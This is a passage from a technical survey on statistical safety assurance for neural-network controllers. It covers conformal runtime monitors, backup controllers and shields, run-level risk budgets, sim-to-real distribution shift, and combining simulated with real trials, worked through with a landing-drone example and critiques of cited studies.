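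Cairoli and colleagues apply the same idea to runs that can continue in several distinct ways. For example, a car approaching a crossroads may turn left, turn right or go straight. If right turns are forbidden, the robustness score will be clearly negative for a right turn and clearly positive for the other two choices. A single interval that covers all three is too wide to be useful.

The GenQPM monitor uses a diffusion model to generate many possible futures from the current state, and a classifier sorts them by type. For each type, the monitor takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their scores. It then adjusts the ends of the range by an amount found by ranking the errors in calibration runs of the same type. The adjusted range is meant to contain the true score in 90% of runs of each type.

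In three of the five test cases, the separate intervals were 43% to 53% narrower in total than a single interval. In the crossroads case, GenQPM correctly identified the right turn as the unsafe choice every time. In another case, which involved keeping a safe distance from a second car, the intervals were 18% wider. In a navigation task with two rarely used routes, some intervals were infinitely wide. Coverage within each type ranged from 86% to almost 100%, so it was sometimes slightly below the intended 90%.

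Separate intervals help most when the outcome still depends on the monitored vehicle's own actions, because the vehicle can avoid the unsafe option. If the outcome depends on which way a pedestrian walks, the monitor can describe each possibility but can't determine which one will happen.

### Repeated verdicts

The direct monitor's guarantee covers a single verdict at a step chosen in advance. Real monitors check repeatedly, and how this affects the miss rate depends on how the operator uses the verdicts.

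Suppose the monitor checks a landing at 20 steps, each time with α = 5%. If the operator stops watching after any "safe" verdict, a mistake at any check can do harm. By the union bound, the total miss rate could be as high as 100%. Keeping it at 5% requires α = 0.25% per check and at least 399 calibration runs. Keeping it at 5% with checks at all 500 steps requires α = 0.01% per check and at least 9,999 runs.

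If the operator instead aborts the landing at the first check that doesn't give a "safe" verdict, α doesn't need to be divided. A drone that crashes without warning must have passed every check, including the first. The probability of passing the first check and then crashing is at most 5%, so further checks can't push the miss rate above 5%.

Checking repeatedly causes more unnecessary warnings. If each of the 20 checks independently interrupted 2% of good landings, the operator would break off a third of all good landings. The true figure would probably be lower, since checks close together tend to agree. Likewise, the guarantee for Feldman and colleagues' monitor applies to one moment in each unsafe run, 0.25 seconds before the failure, so checking at other times as well can only add alerts.

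The engineer can also make all 20 verdicts valid together by ranking only the largest of the 20 errors from each calibration run. All 20 errors in a new run then stay below C with probability at least 95%, and 19 calibration runs are enough. C will be larger, though, because early predictions are made further in advance and usually have larger errors.

A check can happen at an event rather than a fixed step, such as when the drone first descends below 2 metres, as long as the engineer applies the same rule to the calibration runs.

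### Judging a run from its log

After a crash, investigators may have only a log with noisy measurements and long gaps. Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, use simulation to judge what could have happened during the gaps. Their tool, Posto, generates random runs and keeps only those that match every recorded measurement to within its margin of error. It then checks those runs against the safety rule.

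If a compatible run breaks the safety rule, the tool reports the system as unsafe. Otherwise it continues until it has checked a set number of compatible runs. In most of the experiments, it checks about 1,145 and then concludes that at least 99% of compatible runs are safe. The zero-failure rule would support the same conclusion with a δ of only about one in 100,000.

One of the three test systems was the underpowered hill-climbing car, again with a neural controller. Posto found no violation in any of the car's logs, and every analysis across the three systems took less than 250 seconds. Logs with more entries took longer to analyze because fewer random runs matched them. For a model of a jet engine, 31% of the simulated runs matched a log that recorded 3% of the steps, but only 2.7% matched one that recorded 11%.

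A violating run found this way is only one of many histories that fit the log, and the real system may have followed a safe one. Ghosh and André therefore go too far when they describe the violating run as a "real execution of the actual system". A noisier log allows more histories, so it can make a system look unsafe even if nothing went wrong.

Unlike conformal prediction, this method estimates the probability of a violation given what the log records about this run. A live monitor could in principle do the same by keeping only simulated landings that match the drone's first 300 steps, but that would take far longer than the four seconds available.

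## Switching to a backup controller and certifying the pair

If the monitor correctly predicts at step 300 that the drone will miss the pad, the drone will still miss unless something changes its course. A backup controller, which is simpler or more cautious, takes over when the monitor issues a warning. For the landing drone, it could stop the descent and hover, which counts as safe under the rule used so far. The pair is safe only if the warning comes in time and the backup succeeds from the state in which it takes over.

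*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which the backup failed. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a learned safety filter could override it before the wax overheated. The filter was trained on ordinary camera images, which show temperature poorly. On average it intervened well below the temperature limit, but in 17 of 20 trials its backup left the pan on the hotplate. The team then trained another version to predict infrared images as well. This version still used only the ordinary camera when deployed, but its backup lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

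### A budget based on the first warning

An unsafe run either has no warning before the violation, or it has a warning and becomes unsafe anyway. No run does both, so

p = P(violation before any warning) + P(warning) · P(unsafe after takeover, given a warning).

Suppose at most 1% of landings go wrong without a warning, the monitor warns in at most 10%, and the backup fails in at most 2% of takeovers. Then

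p ≤ 1% + 10% × 2% = 1.2%.

A warning that comes too late still counts as a warning, so the resulting crash belongs to the second term.

Installing the backup doesn't change the first term. The network chooses every action until the first warning, so under the same gusts, the landing up to that point is the same as it would be without a backup. The engineer can therefore measure the first term and the warning rate with the backup disconnected, by recording when the monitor would have warned. The miss rate α from the previous section bounds the first term if nothing can go wrong before the first check. Any failure after the first warning counts toward the second term, including a crash after the backup has returned control to the network.

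The drift monitor in the previous section warned in 5% of landings and missed failures in about 0.1% of them. With a backup that fails in 2% of takeovers, the failure probability p falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But the network recovers from 82% of early drifts without help, so a backup that fails in more than 18% of takeovers would make the drone less safe.

More warnings reduce the first term but give the backup more chances to fail. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe the extreme case of a monitor so strict that it rejects every input, which makes the network safe but useless.

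The budget doesn't count needless takeovers, though they can make a system impractical. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They set the switching threshold so that the system would miss at most about 12% of spills. With full bottles, 7 of 50 trials (14%) ended in a spill, which is consistent with the target. With empty bottles, nothing could spill, but the camera-only version switched to its backup in 82% of trials. Adding a touch sensor reduced that to 40%.

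### Testing the backup from takeover states

Suppose the backup fails in 0.1% of landings when it flies the drone from an ordinary start. At the first warning, the drone may be low, tilted and moving sideways, and the backup might fail in 20% of landings from such states. The budget is then 1% + 10% × 20% = 3%, whereas using the failure rate from ordinary starts would give 1% + 10% × 0.1% = 1.01%.

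To sample the states in which the backup takes over, the tester lets the network fly until the first warning and then switches to the backup. The gust that pushed the drone off course has to continue after the switch, because resetting the wind would make the test too easy. Each landing gives at most one takeover state, so the states are independent draws. Showing with 99% confidence that the backup fails in at most 2% of takeovers requires 228 takeovers without a failure. If the monitor warns in 10% of landings, the test needs about 2,280 landings.

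### Simulating the backup before each action

Model predictive shielding checks the backup in simulation every time the network proposes an action. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) gives the example of a driving robot whose backup applies the brakes. The program simulates the network's next action, followed by braking. If the robot would stop safely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, from a state that passed the same check one step earlier.

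One simulation of the backup controller is enough to check an action if the system has no randomness. When there are random disturbances, Li and Bastani simulate the backup N times and fit a box (a range for every state variable) around the simulated states at each step of its plan. The action passes if all the boxes lie within the safe region and the last one lies where a simple controller can hold the system steady.

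Two things can go wrong with a box. A new run of the backup may fall outside it, with probability up to ε₁, or the N simulations may have been unrepresentative, with probability up to δ₁. Let T be the number of steps in the backup's plan, and call a state recoverable if the backup succeeds from it with probability at least 1 − (T + 1)ε₁. By Li and Bastani's theorem, if the current state is recoverable, the next one is too, with probability at least

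1 − 2(T + 1)δ₁.

This covers one step, and a landing has 500. By the union bound, the chance of at least one wrong check is at most 500 × 2(T + 1)δ₁. Even if every check is right, the gust after an accepted action may carry the drone to a state from which the backup fails, with probability up to (T + 1)ε₁ each time. If the drone starts in a recoverable state, and the backup keeps control after taking over and can hold the drone safely until the end, the total is

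p ≤ H(T + 1)(ε₁ + 2δ₁).

With H = 500 and T + 1 = 50, the multiplier is 25,000, so keeping the ε₁ part below 1% requires ε₁ to be below four in ten million. Reducing δ₁ adds few simulations because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ₁, but N grows with 1/ε₁². For a drone with twelve state variables, the paper's formula requires more than 10^15 simulations before every action. The scenario approach would require only about 150 million, because 24 numbers determine the box, but that is still far too many to run in the 20 milliseconds between decisions.

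In practice, Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations and computed the boxes once from a fixed state, then reused them, shortcuts that they acknowledge break the guarantee. They tested the method on Cartpole and on two simulated particles that steer around obstacles. The shielded controllers stayed safe in every run, while the networks alone were often unsafe. In the hardest task, shielding lowered the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%. Each task apparently had 150 runs, 50 for each of three random seeds. If these were independent, the zero-failure rule gives p ≤ 2% with 95% confidence, a much tighter bound than the theorem could give with 1,500 simulations.

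### Shields and accumulated risk

A shield also accepts or replaces each action, but it usually relies on a model analysed beforehand. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) describes the classical version, which allows an action only if every possible outcome leaves a guaranteed way to avoid danger. A classical shield makes any controller safe and never interferes with one that is already perfectly safe. In gusty wind, though, almost every action has a tiny chance of ending badly, so the shield may block nearly everything.

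Engineers therefore allow each action a little risk, but this doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. In an example from Heck and colleagues, a controller can choose to take a 10% risk twice, and then faces a 10% risk that it can't avoid. Taking the first risk and declining the second gives a failure probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, so a shield that checks each action separately against a 20% limit allows it. At the second option the probability of failure from then on is again 19%, so the shield allows that too. A controller that takes both risks fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

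*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield of this kind. The shield allows an action if careful behaviour afterwards would keep the risk over the next h steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. In the Crossroads task, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one, where it may slip at any of 100 steps. In the Gravity task, the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it.

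| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe runs, Crossroads | Unsafe runs, Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% |

With no shield, 40.1% of Crossroads runs were also unsafe, so a short lookahead had no effect there. A longer lookahead made Gravity safer but cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. In a third task, about aircraft collisions, 8.3% of runs were unsafe even with a 100-step lookahead, so the 5% limit on each decision was not a bound on p.

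### Giving each run a risk budget

A shield can limit the risk of a whole run by keeping track of the risk already taken. In Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each run starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted ε. Before each action, the controller proposes how to divide its remaining budget y among the possible next states s′. The shield accepts only if

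Σ_{s′} P(s′) · y(s′) ≤ y,

where P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′. An unsafe state needs a budget of 1, and any other state needs at least the lowest failure probability achievable from there.

In the example with two optional risks, the budget starts at 20%. If the controller takes the first risk, the rule requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × y′ ≤ 0.2, which leaves a budget y′ of at most 11.1%. The second risk needs 19%, so the shield blocks it, while the careful choice needs only 10%. Like the barrier function in an earlier section, the budget never rises on average, so p can't exceed the initial budget.

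The calculation requires transition probabilities, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate from samples. They compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition, divide a total error probability δ of 5% among the intervals, and require the inequality to hold for every set of probabilities within them. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for any controller that obeys the shield, even a network still in training, so retraining the network doesn't require a new safety test.

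The tests used small versions of media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When samples were limited, shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level, while the interval-based shields met it. In a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were too wide to build a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the main evidence for the guarantee is the proof. Like the unbounded claims in an earlier section, the guarantee requires extra knowledge about the possible transitions. Applying it to the landing drone would also require a coarser model with finitely many states.

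The controller has to declare its budget because, as Heck and colleagues proved, a shield that observes only the current run cannot enforce a limit on failure probability without interfering with some controllers that meet it. Suppose a gust pushes the drone left or right with equal probability, and the permitted failure probability is 50%. A controller that crashes only on the left meets the limit, as does one that crashes only on the right, but a controller that crashes on both sides does not. When the drone goes left and begins to crash, nothing in the run so far shows what the controller would have done on the right. A shield that allows both crashes therefore permits a failure probability of 100%, and one that blocks either crash interferes with a controller that met the limit.

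Heck and colleagues accept some interference with the controller and build their shields from logs of earlier behaviour. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then add a choice from the logs if even the worst controller allowed by the enlarged shield would meet the safety limit. The shield can change only between runs, because changing it during a run can break the guarantee.

### Leaving the shield off where the network is safe

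Checking every action takes time, and a replacement action may interfere with the task. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reduces both problems by verifying part of the controller in advance. A large model interprets camera images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network chooses the action from these numbers and simple sensor readings, such as distances measured by a laser scanner.

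A verifier then searches for regions of the input space where the small network obeys the safety rules, whatever numbers the large model might send. In four simulated set-ups, the verifier certified 79% to 99% of the input space and took from 23 seconds to 55 minutes. During a run, the shield checks actions only outside the certified regions.

Without the shield, up to 2.7% of simulated episodes contained a violation. With the shield, none did, and it replaced 0.09% to 1.13% of actions. It lowered the success rate of the controller with the most violations from 80% to 68%. On a real wheeled robot, 28% of trials without the shield ended in a collision, compared with none of the 18 trials with it. The success rate was 61% in both cases. At 95% confidence, 18 trials without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%.

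The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The verifier allows up to 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe, and the robot may spend far more than 0.5% of its time there. Corsi and colleagues therefore bound the share of steps with violations by multiplying the 0.5% by the certified share of the input space and by the highest density of the robot's visits, which is 1 when visits are spread evenly. If that density is 100 and 79% of the space is certified, the bound allows violations in up to 39% of steps.

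### Certifying whole runs of the pair

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) first calibrates the switch to the backup controller and then tests the pair. In its simulation, a car overtakes a slower vehicle while another approaches. The car's ordinary controller drives straight ahead and ignores both vehicles. A learned function predicts the safety margin the backup controller could keep, starting from any given state.

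The first phase compares these predictions with the margins the backup achieves from 10,000 states, and uses conformal prediction to find an allowance C for overestimates. The car switches to the backup whenever the margin predicted after its next ordinary action is C or less.

With α = 6%, the team ran 50 trials of each version. The ordinary controller alone had violations in 46% of trials. Pairing it with each of five separately trained backups in turn gave rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22%. A version that combined the backups, choosing the one with the best predicted margin after subtracting each backup's allowance, had violations in 4%.

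The backup with the 22% rate also had the largest allowance, so it took over while the other vehicles were still far away. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the early takeover was the problem because it put the backup in unfamiliar situations. The backup had trained mainly on states where the ordinary controller was about to fail. The calibration states came from runs that switched at a predicted margin of zero, and adding the allowance changed which states the car reached. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the first phase's guarantee therefore may not apply to the new switch.

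The second phase solves this by running the finished pair from N fresh start states and counting the k runs with a violation. The theorem gives the probability of a safe run a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. This treats a fixed probability as if it were random, but the resulting confidence limit is exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound. For example, two violations in 50 runs support a violation probability p of at most 12% with 95% confidence.

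### Adding budgets or testing the pair

To show p ≤ 1.2% with 99% confidence, an engineer can either test whole runs or add up the budget from the first example. Testing whole runs requires 382 landings with the finished pair, all without a failure.

Adding up the budget requires three separate claims, each with a third of δ. The first needs 568 landings without an unannounced violation, the second needs 283 takeovers without a failure, and the third is that the warning rate is below 10%. If the monitor warns in 8% of landings, collecting the takeovers takes about 3,500 landings, which is also enough to establish the third claim. The budget requires about nine times as many landings.

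Testing the monitor and the backup separately shows the engineer which one causes most of the risk. Replacing the backup affects only the takeover failure rate, so the other two results remain valid, whereas a test of whole runs has to start again. For a simple backup, the engineer may also be able to calculate a bound that holds from every state in a region, and therefore for any distribution of takeover states within it. Combining component guarantees is harder in general, and Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work for their own monitored networks. Here the sum is simple because the backup's failure rate is already conditional on a warning.

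Changing the monitor's threshold can change all three numbers in the budget. A stricter threshold misses fewer failures but causes more takeovers and changes the states in which takeovers happen. The result for the whole pair also no longer applies, so the engineer needs a new test. If the engineer tries five thresholds and wants to deploy any that passes, dividing δ among them raises the number of clean landings required for each threshold from 382 to 515.

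## When real conditions differ from the sampled ones

A bound from sampled runs holds only for the path measure that produced them. If the runs came from a simulator, the real drone's path measure will be slightly different, because the simulator only approximates the wind, motors and camera images. This distribution shift is often called the sim-to-real gap. Shifts can also appear later, for example when winter arrives or a propeller wears down.

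### Adding the simulator's error to the bound

Let p_sim be the violation probability in the simulator and p_real the one in reality. The total variation distance Δ between the two path measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of runs:

Δ = ½ · Σ_x |P_real(x) − P_sim(x)|.

The unsafe runs are one such set, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + Δ.

More simulated runs tighten the bound on p_sim but leave Δ unchanged.

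Small errors at each step can add up to a large Δ. Suppose the simulator and reality have the same start distribution, and from any given state and action, their distributions over the next state are at most 0.0001 apart. We can then draw the two next states together so that they agree with probability at least 0.9999. They agree for all 500 steps with probability at least 0.9999^500, or about 95.1%. Therefore

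Δ ≤ 1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 4.9%.

If 459 simulated landings without a failure support p_sim ≤ 1% with 99% confidence, the bound for the real drone is 5.9%, because the simulator can miss a failure probability of 4.9%. This happens, for example, if a real motor cuts out with probability 0.0001 per step and crashes the drone, and the simulator has no such fault. Keeping the gap Δ below 0.1 percentage points would require a mismatch of at most two in a million per step.

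### Why the distance is hard to measure

Δ counts harmless differences as much as harmful ones. Suppose random gusts move the drone by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step, and the simulator gets the average movement slightly wrong. A mismatch of 0.0001 then corresponds to an average error of only 2.5 micrometres. Without any randomness, even a one-micrometre error makes every simulated run different from the real one, so Δ is 100% even though the drone lands just as safely.

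Without further knowledge of the physics, measuring Δ also takes at least as many real landings as measuring p_real directly. For example, if the simulated drone never fails, showing that Δ is at most 1% also shows that p_real is at most 1%.

An engineer can more easily show that Δ is large than that it is small. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 60% of runs it wasn't trained on, half of them simulated and half real. Its accuracy can't exceed (1 + Δ)/2, so Δ is at least about 20%. But an accuracy of 50% doesn't show that Δ is small, because the classifier may just be poor.

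### Bounding the gap from paired runs

Engineers can instead measure how much a safety-relevant quantity differs between simulation and reality. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compares robustness scores for a four-legged robot in simulation and in several real environments. The method searches for the test condition with the lowest average score in simulation, and separately for the one with the largest average gap between simulated and real scores. The real average score is then at least the lowest simulated average minus the largest gap.

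If the drone's lowest simulated average were 0.4 metres and the largest gap 0.15, the real average would be at least 0.25 metres in every test condition. But an average of 0.25 can hide many failures, for example if 80% of landings have a margin of 0.5 metres and 20% miss by 0.75. The search also relies on an assumption about how smoothly the scores vary between conditions.

The same team's *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap over a single step of a simple model. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its next state with the model's prediction. The largest error in 600 observations of small wheeled robots was 0.198. The zero-failure rule then gives 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of errors are larger. For a four-legged robot, the team used 100 observations to set an error limit that is exceeded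 at most 3% of the time.

They then added random disturbances to the model, up to this limit, and searched for a controller that was safe in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. In hardware tests, all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded. At 95% confidence, these runs alone are consistent with failure rates of up to 7.2% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged robot.

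The simulated result doesn't give a tighter bound for real runs. A scenario lasts up to 200 steps, and if each step independently has a 0.5% chance of an error above the limit, 63% of 200-step runs will contain at least one such error. Showing that at most 1% of runs contain one would take about 60,000 observations. The existing observations also came from random positions and commands, which may differ from those the controller produces.

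The disturbances in the model were also random in direction, whereas a real error may always point the same way. Over 200 steps without correction, random errors of up to 1 centimetre in either direction typically add up to about 8 centimetres, while a constant error of 1 centimetre adds up to 2 metres. Feedback from the controller reduces both, but a test with random errors may be a poor guide to how well the controller handles a constant one.

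Engineers can reuse one-step measurements for a new controller, as long as it stays within the sampled states and commands. If they had recorded complete real runs instead, they would have to repeat them.

A single limit for all states can be larger than necessary for some of them. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) therefore lets the limit depend on the state and action. An earlier controller, designed on the assumption that the simulator had no randomness, had steered a small wheeled robot into a collision in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one start position. The new method repeats each action many times and bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average next state. The proof supports the stated confidence for each state and action separately, but not for all of them at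 once. The method measures the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, not the gap between that simulator and reality.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference uses real trials to correct an estimate from simulation. The engineer runs n landings both in reality and in a simulated copy of the same situation, plus N more in simulation only. Let y_i be 1 if real landing i fails and 0 otherwise, and let f be the same score in simulation. The estimate is

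p̂ = (1/N) · Σ_j f_j + (1/n) · Σ_i (y_i − f_i).

Suppose 2% of 10,000 simulated landings fail. In another 100 landings, each run both in reality and in simulation, four fail in reality and one in simulation. Adding the difference of 3 percentage points to the 2% gives an estimated real failure rate of 5%. On average, this correction cancels the simulator's error, however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that the situations in both sets of landings come from the same distribution.

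The SureSim method, from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), turns this into an interval that is valid for any number of trials. They took a robot arm whose network had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a toy tomato on a plate, and tested how well it handled other objects, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

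With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. By the team's measure, getting the same width without simulation would have taken over 25% more hardware testing. Each object's real score was an average over five attempts, so the 60 objects required 300 physical trials.

The gain from simulation depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones. For the tomato network, the correlation was 0.72. For a larger, general-purpose network, it was 0.59 in one set of start positions, where the method needed about 20% fewer trials. In an easier set, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help. Running more simulations, up to 50,000, did not narrow the interval beyond a limit set by the 60 real results.

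The team met one condition of the proof only approximately, because the additional simulated objects came from a separate online collection, which the team filtered to resemble the real objects. If those objects are easier or harder to grasp in simulation, the estimate is biased, and the interval doesn't account for that bias.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the simulated results a weight that depends on the correlation ρ. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

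(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)) · Var(y).

One study compared real drives with simulations reconstructed from the drives' own recordings. For the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation ρ between real and simulated results was 0.995. Adding 781 simulations to 138 real drives cut the variance of the estimate by 83%, a reduction that would have taken 807 real drives without simulation. For a four-legged robot's speed error, ρ was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulations to 200 real trials barely changed the variance.

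Training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used up some of the pairs. Overall, the variance fell by about 6%. Achieving the same variance with real trials alone would have taken about 6% more runs, not the 38% more that Luo and colleagues report.

Badithela and colleagues also point out that the intervals in *Sim2Val* depend on an estimated variance, so their confidence level isn't guaranteed for small samples. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the paired approach with guaranteed intervals for delicate manipulation tasks. It reconstructs each real scene in simulation from images and gives about 90% of the error budget to the correction because real trials are scarce.

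These methods work better for average performance than for rare failures. Suppose 1% of landings fail in reality and 1% in simulation, and half of the failures in each occur in the same situations. The correlation is then about 0.49, so even unlimited simulation reduces the number of real landings needed by only about a quarter. The limit on guaranteed bounds is stricter. After 100 real landings without a failure, no method can guarantee a failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence unless it assumes something about the simulator, because the real drone may have a fault that the simulator lacks.

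### Testing on hardware alone

Testing on real hardware avoids the simulator's error, but the number of trials is usually small. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. They ran 50 trials in each of two new settings. The robot succeeded in 38 trials when no other red object was in view, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate with 95% confidence. It succeeded in only four when another red object was nearby, which gives a lower bound of 3.5%.

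This bound is slightly tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. Two testers with the same results can therefore report slightly different bounds.

In simulation, the team also changed colours in five tasks. A green can and a beige floor badly hurt one network's performance, while a blue cube made little difference to another's. Guessing which changes matter is hard, so the team recommends testing directly in the new conditions. Those conditions also have to stay the same throughout the test, and they may not if, for example, the sun sets during it.

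| Test | Real data | Additional simulations | Resulting interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues, tomato network | 60 objects, 5 trials each | 700 objects | 0.16 wide, or 0.187 without simulation (90%) |
| Luo and colleagues, closest distance | 138 drives | 781 | About 1.7 wide, or 4.0 without simulation (95%) |
| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 200 trials | 400 | About 0.018 wide with or without simulation (95%) |
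| Vincent and colleagues, no other red object | 50 trials | None | Success rate of 62% to 87% (95%, Clopper-Pearson) |
| Akella and colleagues, wheeled robots | 40 runs | Not used in this interval | Failure rate of 0% to 7.2% (95%) |

The intervals measure different things, so their widths aren't directly comparable between studies. None comes close to supporting a real failure probability of 1%.

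### Monitors with an allowance for shift

Like an offline bound, the guarantee of a monitor calibrated in simulation may not hold when real conditions differ from the simulated ones. The monitors of Lindemann and colleagues set their error limit C by conformal prediction, which requires the live run to come from the same distribution over trajectories as the calibration runs.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume a known limit on the shift and calibrate more strictly. If the total variation distance is at most Δ, an event with probability 1 − α + Δ in simulation has probability at least 1 − α in reality. The engineer therefore sorts the K calibration errors and takes C to be the k-th smallest, where

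k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α + Δ)⌉.

This is the standard rule with α − Δ in place of α. The paper also covers other distance measures, for which the correction takes a short numerical calculation.

C is finite only if Δ is below α and K is at least (1 − α + Δ)/(α − Δ). With α = 5%, a Δ of 4% raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 99. If Δ is 5% or more, the monitor can never declare a run safe, however many calibration runs the engineer collects. The landing drone needs an α of about 0.1%, so Δ would have to be below about 0.1% too. The mismatch of 0.0001 per step allows a Δ almost 50 times that limit.

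Both of the paper's tests took place in simulation. In the first, the team took one recorded flight of a simulated F-16 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They set α to 20% and the shift limit to 14.2%. With 2,000 calibration runs, the correction for shift raised C from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. Over 50 repetitions, the direct monitor reached the intended 80% coverage only with this correction, while two versions of the more cautious indirect monitor reached it without one.

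In the second test, a robot arm carried a box past a human inspector, and the box's start position shifted by 1 centimetre in each of two directions. The team set the shift limit for the direct monitor to 5.1%. But the old and new start areas, both 20 centimetres square, overlap by about 90%, so the distance between the old and new distributions of paths is about 10%. The 5.1% limit can still be valid because the monitor uses only one number per run, the prediction error, and the distributions of that number may be closer together.

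They estimated that figure from 800 runs under each set of conditions. A team with 800 real runs could calibrate the monitor on them and would need no correction, but without real runs it has to guess Δ, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the guess is.

### Monitors that adjust as they go

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, requires no limit on the shift. It changes the monitor's strictness after each prediction:

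α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t).

Here α is the target rate, α_t is the level used for prediction t, and γ is the step size. The error indicator e_t is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the monitor's limit (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers α_t from 5% to 4.05%, so the next limit is wider. Nineteen predictions within the limit then raise α_t back to 5%.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T predictions that start with α₁ = α,

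(1/T) · Σ_t e_t = α + (α − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

If α_t falls to zero or below, the monitor allows for any possible error, so it can't miss and α_t rises again. α_t therefore never falls below −γ. With the settings above, the average miss rate after 1,000 predictions is at most 5.6%, however the weather changes.

However, this is a long-run average and doesn't establish safety for any particular run, since all 56 permitted misses could happen in one storm. A useless monitor could achieve the same average by setting an unlimited error margin for 19 out of 20 predictions and a margin of zero for the twentieth. The method also needs feedback after each prediction on whether it was right, which for the landing drone may come as a crash.

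Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that the update treats a near miss and a catastrophe alike. They replace e_t with

e_t · (1 + κc_t),

where c_t measures the severity of a safety violation from 0 to 1 and κ is a weight. With κ = 10, a miss that leads to a violation of severity 0.5 counts six times. It lowers α_t from 5% to below zero, so the monitor allows for the largest possible error for about the next 20 predictions.

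Their controller picks only actions whose predicted safety margin is larger than the current limit on the prediction error. If such an action always exists, a violation can happen only when the prediction error exceeds that limit. The long-run violation rate is then at most α, and the average severity, counting safe steps as zero, is at most α/κ, or 0.5% in this example. But when the error limit is at its maximum, there may be no such action. Wu and colleagues report substantially fewer and less severe violations than with the standard update. Their guarantee is a long-run average, so it doesn't rule out a severe violation in the next run.

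### Checking the assumptions behind the guarantee

Another kind of monitor checks whether the offline guarantee still applies. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. An exhaustive tool had verified its neural controller under six assumptions:

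- The vehicle is in a state that the verification covered.
- It responds to commands as the model predicts, within an error limit.
- The measured distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a limit.
- The measured position and direction of the pipeline are accurate to within a limit.
- The detector doesn't miss an obstacle.
- It doesn't report an obstacle that isn't there.

At run time, a separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. The probability that all relevant assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, because the vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails. Murky water can cause several assumptions to fail together, so the estimates can't be multiplied as if they were independent. The union bound doesn't require independence, so if each of five assumptions holds with probability 99%, all five hold with probability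 at least 95%.

Leaving out irrelevant assumptions gives a higher bound. When the detector reports an obstacle, the only relevant error is a false report, and when it reports nothing, the only relevant error is a missed obstacle. The paper's explanation of this is correct, but its formula swaps the two cases, so a monitor built from the formula would ignore the danger of a missed obstacle whenever the detector reports nothing.

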